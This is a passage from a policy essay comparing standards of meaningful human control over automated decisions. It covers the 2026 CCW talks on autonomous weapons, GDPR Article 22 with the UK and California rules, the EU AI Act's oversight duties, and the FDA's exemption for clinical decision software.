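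These states have a point, because a commander who launches a weapon without being able to anticipate or limit its effects is already breaking the law, and the rolling text mostly repeats this. The ICRC partly concedes this by asking for additions so that the text "does not merely restate" humanitarian law. A strict rule on human control could also exclude a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than soldiers doing the same job.

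The existing rules do not say how long a weapon may search for targets or what its operator must know, so two governments can give very different answers and both claim to comply. Austria warned the preparatory meeting about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". After a bad strike, investigators may find it hard to prove what the commander expected, but they can easily establish whether a weapon stayed active beyond a fixed limit. A treaty would help most if it set limits of that kind. One that said only "context-appropriate" would leave governments about as free as they are now.

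### The Geneva talks in 2026

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later the number had risen to 76, including six states that were not parties to the convention.

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a revised draft. The transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that he had softened the paragraph on understanding because understanding "is difficult to ensure". The new version would ensure only that understanding is possible, so a weapon with a clear manual could satisfy it even if the operator had never read the manual. Brazil and Canada nevertheless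 called the draft a "landing zone", and Switzerland warned against diluting it further.

On the last day, American and Russian diplomats reworked the draft for almost 15 hours, IANS reports, citing the *Washington Post*. The two delegations removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack, according to the newspaper, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed discussions. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to its requests for comment.

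The experts adopted their report by consensus early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other losses, including references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethical considerations, and to the design and development of weapons. The report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, though the exact phrase became "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted this one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

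The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account from the side that wanted a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal, and the majority gave up more and more of theirs to keep Russia and the United States on board. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

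The experts therefore have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The September text on human control is not binding, and states can strengthen it, keep it or drop it in the new talks.

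### Approving targets one by one

People usually picture human control as an operator approving each target. In this first test case, software analyses images and intercepted messages to propose people or buildings to attack, and an officer accepts or rejects each proposal.

Much of this practice may fall outside the Geneva text. A program that only proposes targets does not engage them, so it is not an autonomous weapon on the experts' definition. The definition depends on what a system can do, as In den Bosch explained in September, so a system that could fire by itself would apparently count even if its operator always approved the targets. Article 36 (2025) noted that the phrase "integrated combination" of parts in an early draft could suggest a single physical unit, although the software that picks a target may be far from the weapon that hits it. The deleted provision on reviewing AI-identified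 targets would have mattered most for systems like these.

Reports from recent wars suggest how much such reviews can vary. IANS, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the US military used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The IANS report includes no Pentagon response. The number of targets alone does not show whether the review was adequate. One officer checking them all in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each, while a hundred officers dividing the targets among themselves would have had well over two hours for each.

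In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. Some said they had spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said that its systems were tools for analysts and that analysts must examine each target independently.

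Both accounts would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every target, because an officer gives approval in each. If the magazine's sources were right, the officers were close to the button-pressers Roff and Moyes described. An independent examination could amount to meaningful control, but the officer would need the freedom to say no and enough time to study evidence from outside the system, such as recent images of the building. Even then, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken the review.

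Approval can also come too late to make much difference. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. Its criteria were broad because they had to fit many such missiles from around the world. The jet's identification system was probably not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A person decided to fire, but relied mostly on a classification whose rules other people had written long before. Narrower criteria suited to Iraq's missiles might have saved the jet more reliably than a second officer in the battery.

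### Limits set in advance

The second test case is a warship's automatic gun. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, so the gun would often be useless if an officer had to approve each engagement.

People can still control the gun by making their decisions earlier. The captain decides when to switch it on and which directions it covers. Engineers, or the captain, set the speeds and flight paths that count as a threat. The captain can keep the gun off near civilian air routes, and an officer can switch it off if it behaves strangely. If these people understand the gun and remain responsible for it, the arrangement includes nearly everything on the rolling text's list. It can also meet the conditions of tracking and tracing. Turkey's statement explicitly defends functions that a weapon performs within parameters a person has authorised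 beforehand. Directive 3000.09 also treats such guns leniently, exempting certain defensive systems from its senior review if an operator supervises them.

So a weapon can meet the standard without anyone checking its individual decisions. This is reasonable for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, where few other things look like its targets and each engagement lasts only seconds. It is much less reasonable for a weapon that searches a city for several days, even though its operators could describe their control in the same terms.

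When people don't approve each target, they lose the chance to catch a particular mistake before it does harm. The officer who supervises the ship's gun may be able to prevent a second wrong shot, but not the first. Limits also depend on facts that can change after someone sets them, as with the ICRC's bus. And an error in the limits affects every engagement they apply to, whereas if officers approve targets one by one, a careless officer's errors may stop when a more careful colleague takes over.

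Proportionality is also harder to judge in advance. An officer who looks at a particular building can compare the people likely to be inside with the value of destroying it. Someone who sets limits beforehand has to make that comparison for a whole class of attacks, using the worst case or an average. The two judgments may hardly differ at sea, where most incoming missiles have no civilians near them, but they can differ greatly in a town, where the risk to civilians can change from one street to the next.

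Under this arrangement, most of the checking moves to before the weapon is used. To be 95 per cent confident that its gun would fire on an airliner in fewer than one in a thousand encounters, a navy would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials. A navy would use such trials to show that a gun is predictable and reliable, the two qualities that the experts' text stopped requiring in September.

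## Data protection law: when a human review counts as real

An organisation can usually reconsider a refused loan or a rejected job application. Data protection law, which governs what organisations do with information about people, can therefore allow a person to step in both before a decision takes effect and after someone complains about it. The law uses the standard of meaningful human involvement to distinguish a decision a person took from a solely automated one.

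### What Article 22 restricts

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and an EU directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). In 1992, while preparing that directive and before psychologists had named automation bias, the European Commission warned that software's results look objective, so the people using them may give them too much weight and abdicate their responsibility.

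The present rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied in the EU since 2018. It gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention as examples of similarly serious effects.

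Article 22 is worded as a right, but European regulators and the EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody objects. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Convenience alone doesn't make automation necessary, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 suggest that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist.

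An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

### A person before the decision, or after it

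If a person was meaningfully involved beforehand, Article 22 does not apply, so it gives no right to human intervention afterwards.

A poor human review can therefore leave someone with fewer rights than no review at all. Suppose two banks refuse the same woman a loan because both have confused her with someone who has a similar name. At the first bank, software refuses her on its own, so she can demand that a person review the case, and that person may notice the mistake. At the second, a loan officer spends three minutes on her file and confirms the refusal without noticing the mistake. If those three minutes count as meaningful involvement, Article 22 gives her no right to a second review, though she can still ask to see her data and have errors corrected.

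Regulators and courts therefore have good reason to be strict about what counts as meaningful human review. A lenient standard would weaken the prohibition and deny the remedy to the people who need it.

Under the 2017 guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A review does not count if the employee routinely applies the computer's output without any influence on the result. Authority is fairly easy to establish, because an organisation can show who may overrule the software and whether they need a manager's permission.

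Competence is harder to define, because it could mean knowing the job, knowing the software, or being able to tell when the software is wrong. A loan officer with twenty years' experience who sees only a score and a refusal knows the job but may not be able to tell when the software is wrong.

### What the courts have required

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. The applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to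 a refusal almost every time.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender would have to explain a score it did not understand. The ruling also means that having a person at the end of the process does not automatically make the decision human.

The Court did not define "strongly", and counting how often reviewers agree with a score would not show how strongly they rely on it. Suppose a lender's staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. They may be deferring to the score, or they may have studied each application and concluded that the score was nearly always right. The more accurate a system is, the more often a careful reviewer will agree with it, and the harder it will be to distinguish that reviewer's decisions from a careless one's.

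Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. Saying how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

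Such an explanation helps people contest a decision. If the agency tells a customer that five years at the same address would have raised her score from 48 to 60, and she has lived at hers for six, she can correct the record. But the explanation does not show her, or anyone reviewing the decision, whether people who have moved recently are less likely to pay.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt more directly with the reviewers. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal whom it suspected of fraud, and said that members of its risk team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed, finding that human involvement in the decisions had been little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.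 So the company had to prove that the review was real, but the court did not require figures on how often the reviewers had cleared an innocent driver.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a similar but much larger case, for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about it. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

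### The proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have turned Article 22 from a right into a list of circumstances in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. It would also have made clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could take the same decision.

The second change would remove a test of whether a human could make the decision. Under the present text, an applicant can argue that a bank did not need to automate a decision its staff could make, but the Commission's wording would make the staff's ability irrelevant.

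The change may not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council, which represents those states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions no change to Article 22, which may mean that the changes were left out. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, and Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this is likely in February 2027. Article 22 remains unchanged until the institutions agree on a text.

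### The UK's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from 5 February 2026. The UK regulator describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. British organisations can now generally use software alone to make significant decisions, though tighter limits apply when sensitive data is involved. They must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request.

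Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. The regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 that adds some detail.

The ICO's draft on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires the person reviewing a decision to step in before the organisation applies it, while a different outcome is still possible. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. This is nearly the opposite of the approach to a warship's automatic gun, which people control mainly by setting limits beforehand. The two approaches overlap in very simple cases. If a shop decides which payment cards it takes and a terminal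 applies that rule, the draft treats the decision as the shop's own.

Under the draft, the reviewer must also be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter it.

According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft guidance gives more attention to training than the older guidance did. Under the draft, reviewers should understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The chapter on complaints, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), has almost the same list for people who review a decision afterwards, but leaves out "logic". If the omission is deliberate, it is hard to justify, since someone investigating a complaint probably needs to understand the system's reasoning at least as well as the original reviewer does.

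Reviewers should also consider the data behind the decision, though this may not reveal errors in it. In one of the regulator's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The regulator considers this meaningful human involvement. But if the clock was ten minutes fast, the manager would see the same wrong times and confirm the mistake. To catch the error, she would have to check something else, such as the building's door records, or ask the employee.

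The draft does not address how much time a reviewer needs. A recruiter who goes through 400 applications in a 7.5-hour day has about 68 seconds for each. That might be enough to check for a driving licence but not to compare two careers. A duty to consider the relevant data implies that the reviewer has time to read it. An organisation could use that duty to work out a minimum review time, but the draft contains no instruction to do so.

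The draft requires human involvement in every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. This is reasonable from the point of view of the person whose case went unchecked. But it may also lead an organisation to look quickly at every decision, when it would learn much more about how often the software is wrong by examining a random sample thoroughly. The best arrangement would probably include both.

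None of this is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

### What the regulator found in recruitment

With the draft, the ICO published a report on its discussions with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the main finding, that many employers using these tools "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". Employers often did not realise this. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* adds that they often used the tools without effective human oversight.

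The report covered a small selection of employers, so it cannot show what share of British employers do the same. It does suggest that people inside a company find it hard to tell human decisions from automated ones. An employer may believe that its recruiters decide, because a recruiter's name is on every rejection, even though the software removes most applicants before the recruiter opens the list.

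### California's definition

California sets a standard for the human reviewer in binding regulations. Its rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. They concern technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output. She must review and analyse that output, along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

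The second requirement is useful because it makes the reviewer look beyond the score. An HR manager in California who looked only at the clocking-in data might well fail to meet it if the door records were relevant. The first requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a recruiter can know that 52 is a low score and that the software compares CVs with the job description without knowing whether this particular 52 is a mistake.

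If the technology replaces a significant human decision, such as one about hiring, the business must give notice before using it and explain on request how the technology was used. The business must also let people opt out, with some exceptions. One exception applies if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Another covers hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The hiring exception is unusual because it depends on how well the tool performs, whether or not anyone reviews its decisions.

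### One rejected applicant under the three regimes

Suppose an engineer with a foreign degree applies for a planning job at a logistics company. Software gives each of 1,200 applicants a score out of 100 and marks the 900 who score below 60 for rejection. She scores 52 because the software does not recognise her university. She would have scored 66 if it had counted her degree.

The company could handle her rejection in three ways:

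- The software sends the rejection by itself.
- A recruiter scrolls through the 900 names for ten minutes, less than a second for each, and confirms them all.
- A recruiter who has taken a course on the software opens the engineer's application, reads it for two minutes and considers moving her forward, which she has the authority to do. She does not recognise the university either, so she confirms the rejection.

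In the EU, the first two are solely automated decisions, because ten minutes of scrolling is a token review. The company would need one of the exceptions. It could argue that the number of applicants made automation necessary, but 1,200 is far fewer than tens of thousands. Consent is also doubtful, since an applicant may fear that she won't get the job if she refuses. If an exception applies, she can have a person look at her case, and the explanation required since *Dun & Bradstreet* could show that the software had ignored her degree. If another firm supplied the score and the company drew strongly on it, that firm may itself have made the decision, as SCHUFA did.

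In the UK, the company can generally reject her in either of the first two ways without an exception, as long as it uses no sensitive data. It then has to tell her about the decision and how to challenge it. It must act on a challenge within a month, or three months if the case is complex, and by then somebody else may have the job.

In California, once the rules apply, the company would have to give her advance notice and, on request, an explanation if it used either of the first two ways. She may not be able to opt out or appeal to a person if the company relies on the exception for hiring tools. But that exception would be open to challenge if the tool overlooks foreign degrees, because such a tool may not work for its purpose and could unlawfully discriminate by national origin.

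The third way probably counts as a human decision under all three regimes, because the recruiter had authority and training, read the application and acted before the rejection went out. Some regulators might object that she should have looked up the university. If they do not, the engineer loses the special protection for automated decisions, even though the recruiter repeated the software's mistake.

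### What the evidence can prove

An organisation defending its human reviews will mostly produce documents about the reviewers and their work. These documents are relevant, but all of them could exist even if the reviewers could not tell a right decision from a wrong one.

| Evidence | What it supports | How a reviewer who can't spot errors could still supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Job title or written authority | She may change the outcome | By holding the post |
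| Training record | She has learned how the system works and where it tends to fail | By passing a course that never tested her on real cases |
| Log of files opened and time spent | She looked before the decision took effect | By reading the file and missing the error |
| Written reasons | She considered the case | By putting the software's reasons into her own words |
| Record of overrides | She sometimes disagrees with the system | By disagreeing in the wrong cases |

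Override records come closest to measuring performance. The ICO's draft advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change a decision after a challenge, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. A very low override rate can also suggest that reviewers are approving everything. But the rate alone does not show whether the reviewers were right.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 rejections are wrong. One reviewer overturns 50 rejections, all of them wrong. A second reviewer overturns 50 at random, which on average corrects 5 wrong rejections and changes 45 right ones. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent. The detection rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, is 50 per cent for the first reviewer and 5 per cent for the second. The false-overturn rate, the share of right outputs that a reviewer changes, is zero for the first and 5 per cent for the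 second.

Telling these two apart requires knowing the correct answer independently of both the software and the reviewer. In recruitment, a company rarely knows it, because it never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Some questions do have a definite answer, such as whether the engineer has a degree, so a company could at least measure how many mistakes on those questions its recruiters catch. Neither Article 22, nor the British draft's criteria, nor California's definition of human involvement requires anyone to do so.

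### Dignity, voice and accountability

One reply is that human review was never meant only to catch errors. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, connects the rule with human dignity and says it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, someone about to lose her livelihood is owed the attention of a person who can understand what that loss means, even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software.

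Review also lets people state their case. The engineer can explain what her degree covers, which the software had no way to find out. People value being heard even when it doesn't affect the result. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, let others comment only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and gave the rest no say. The students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say.

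The third reason is accountability. A named person can give reasons, apologise, and face consequences for treating someone badly. An organisation that has to put its employees' names to its decisions may also be more careful about which software it buys.

These are good reasons for human review, and a detection rate would not measure them. A dismissed driver who meets a manager and hears the reasons gains something even if the dismissal stands. But these benefits depend partly on the reviewer's competence. If the manager cannot understand why the software flagged the driver, she has no real reasons to give, and holding her responsible is not much fairer than blaming an officer for a strike he could not foresee. The 1990 experiment also suggests, uncomfortably, that an organisation can make a wrong decision feel fairer by holding a hearing that changes nothing.

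Dignity and voice also support the remedy much better than the exemption. Someone who asks for a review afterwards can put her case to a person and get an answer. When a recruiter looks through a file before the rejection goes out, the applicant doesn't speak to the recruiter and may never learn that she exists, so the applicant gains little dignity and no voice. The main justification for letting that unseen look take the decision outside the rule, and so deny the applicant a right to review, has to be that the recruiter would have noticed if the software was wrong.

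## Product rules: a person must be able to understand and overrule the system

The recruiter who confirmed the engineer's rejection might have noticed the mistake if her screen had shown which degrees the software counted. Product rules try to make such mistakes visible by placing duties on whoever builds the system, before anyone uses it on a real applicant or patient. The European AI Act does this for a long list of uses. An American rule on medical software is narrower and works through an exemption.

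### The five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruiting staff, scoring borrowers or helping to examine asylum claims. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The most relevant articles here, available on the European Commission's website, are Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on deployers, and Article 6 on which systems count as high-risk.

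Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to do five things.

The people overseeing the system must understand what it can and cannot do well enough to monitor it and notice problems. For the recruitment software, this would mean telling the logistics company that the software often fails to recognise foreign universities. The recruiter could then watch for low scores among applicants who studied abroad. This may be the most useful of the five abilities because it helps her decide where to look, but a provider can disclose only the weaknesses it has found.

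They must also "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weaker than it seems, because people can know about the bias and still defer to the machine. A reminder on the screen might be enough to comply. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, examines how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. It also finds that the act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the provider of the recruitment software has little control over whether a recruiter gets 40 or 400 applications a day.

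The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, using any available interpretation tools. A recruiter should know that a score of 52 does not mean a 52 per cent chance that the candidate will do the job well.

Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", or decide not to use the system at all. If the software let recruiters change only scores between 55 and 65, they could not change the engineer's 52, and the design would probably break this rule.

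Finally, they must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For recruitment software, holding back the rejection emails is enough. For software that runs the pumps in a city's water supply, an abrupt stop could be dangerous, so the designers have to work out what a safe state would be.

The list does not include being able to tell whether a particular output is wrong. The article arguably implies this ability, since it requires effective oversight, mentions detecting anomalies, and is meant to prevent or minimise risks. A court might well decide that overseers who miss nearly every error are not effective. But the article sets no detection rate, and a provider that supplied clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button would have a good case that it had complied.

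### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it.

A second person can help a lot if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of the system's false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. But two people who look at the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would probably be between 4 and 20 per cent. The rule also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, again independently, the pair will lose 19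 per cent.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. When police search recordings after an event, Article 26 still forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Applying that ban requires deciding what a person must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated, a question courts also find difficult under Article 22 of the GDPR.

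### The deployer's staff

An override button is useful only if a competent person is there to press it, so Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

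The article does not define competence. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

### When human review affects the risk class

Human review also plays a part in deciding whether a system is high-risk in the first place. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. At least one of four conditions must apply:

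- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed assessment "without proper human review".
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

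The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work.

The act required guidelines on these points by 2 February 2026. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The comment period closed on 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, and the text was still a draft in early September.

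In the draft, "proper" review means review that is "meaningful and comprehensive". For example, software that compares a teacher's marks might find that two similar essays received 11 and 15. It is allowed to flag this after the teacher has finished marking, and it should give information about the discrepancy along with the flag. It is not allowed to work out its own marking criteria from past grades and propose a new mark. Clicking "accept" after a flag is not enough, because a person has to consider the software's finding together with what the teacher originally considered, which presumably means rereading both essays.

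Outside that condition, a human reviewer makes little difference. According to the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because classification depends on what the system is for. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives an example: a tool that ranks job applications stays high-risk even if an HR manager signs off on the final hire. Calling the software's output advice does not exempt it either. Software that gives an official the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome for the case does not.

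Under Article 22, a recruiter's brief but genuine look at a file can take the decision outside the rule. The AI Act avoids this weakness because the software that scored the engineer remains high-risk however carefully the recruiter reads the file.

A reviewer may also lack any real power to change the result. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft to mean that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output. The draft's general passages on human involvement are stricter than this reading might suggest, because software that scores people stays high-risk even if the reviewer has full power to reverse the score. That power matters more for the exemption on earlier decisions, since a review can hardly be meaningful if the reviewer cannot act on what she finds.

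The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Under the draft, the provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

### The postponed dates

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026 to the uses listed in the act, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

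One reason was a delay in the technical standards. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the act, so the standards could eventually settle what effective oversight means in practice. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, records that by then they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management in the organisations that supply AI.

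### The American rule on clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
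2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies the criteria. Under the 2022 version, software generally failed the third criterion if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

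For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical testing. The software should also show the doctor which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. Machine learning does not automatically disqualify a product, but a doctor who sees only a drug's name and a confidence score cannot review the basis for the recommendation.

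Whether a doctor could check software's advice also depends on the time available. The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the reasons and may simply follow the advice.

A program that helps a doctor choose a drug for type 2 diabetes would probably pass. It reads the patient's diagnosis, blood test results and current prescriptions from the record, then lists the drugs that a published guideline recommends. It shows the relevant guideline passage beside each drug, along with the facts about the patient that it relied on. The doctor can read all this during an ordinary appointment and postpone the choice if she is unsure.

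A program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would fail the first criterion because it continuously analyses signals from a hospital patient's monitors. Even if nurses typed in the readings by hand, the program would still fail because it tells the doctor that sepsis is likely within the hour, which makes the decision time-critical. If the warning came from a neural network that gave no reasons, the program would also fail the fourth criterion.

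Hospitals can still use the sepsis program if it fails the test, but its maker has to follow the rules for medical devices, and the FDA may examine evidence of how well the program works before it goes on sale. It is sensible for the law to rely on the doctor when she can check the advice and to have a regulator look at the product when she can't. But this arrangement depends on the assumption that a doctor who can read the reasons will notice when the advice is wrong.

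### Power, reasons and judgment

Human review has nearly opposite effects under the two laws. In the United States, a reviewable basis takes software out of device regulation, whereas in Europe human oversight is one of the duties that come with being regulated. Article 14 requires that a person be able to overrule the system, but is vaguer about how much of its reasoning she must be able to see. The American rule requires access to the reasons. An explicit power to overrule is less necessary there, because a doctor can ignore the program's suggestion and prescribe something else.

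Both are worth having. A recruiter who knows that the engineer's score is wrong can't help her without the power to change it. Reasons can expose some errors immediately. If the diabetes program cites a guideline for adults and the patient is eleven, the doctor will probably notice.

Other errors leave the program's reasons looking sound. Suppose the program ranks metformin first, a common diabetes drug that doctors avoid in patients with severe kidney disease. It cites the guideline correctly and lists the patient's kidney function as normal. The doctor checks the guideline and the patient's record, and both match what the program says. But the kidney test is two years old, and the patient's kidneys have since failed. The doctor has reviewed the basis for the recommendation and is free to choose another drug, but she still prescribes the wrong one. She needed the date of the test, or a new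 test, to catch the error.

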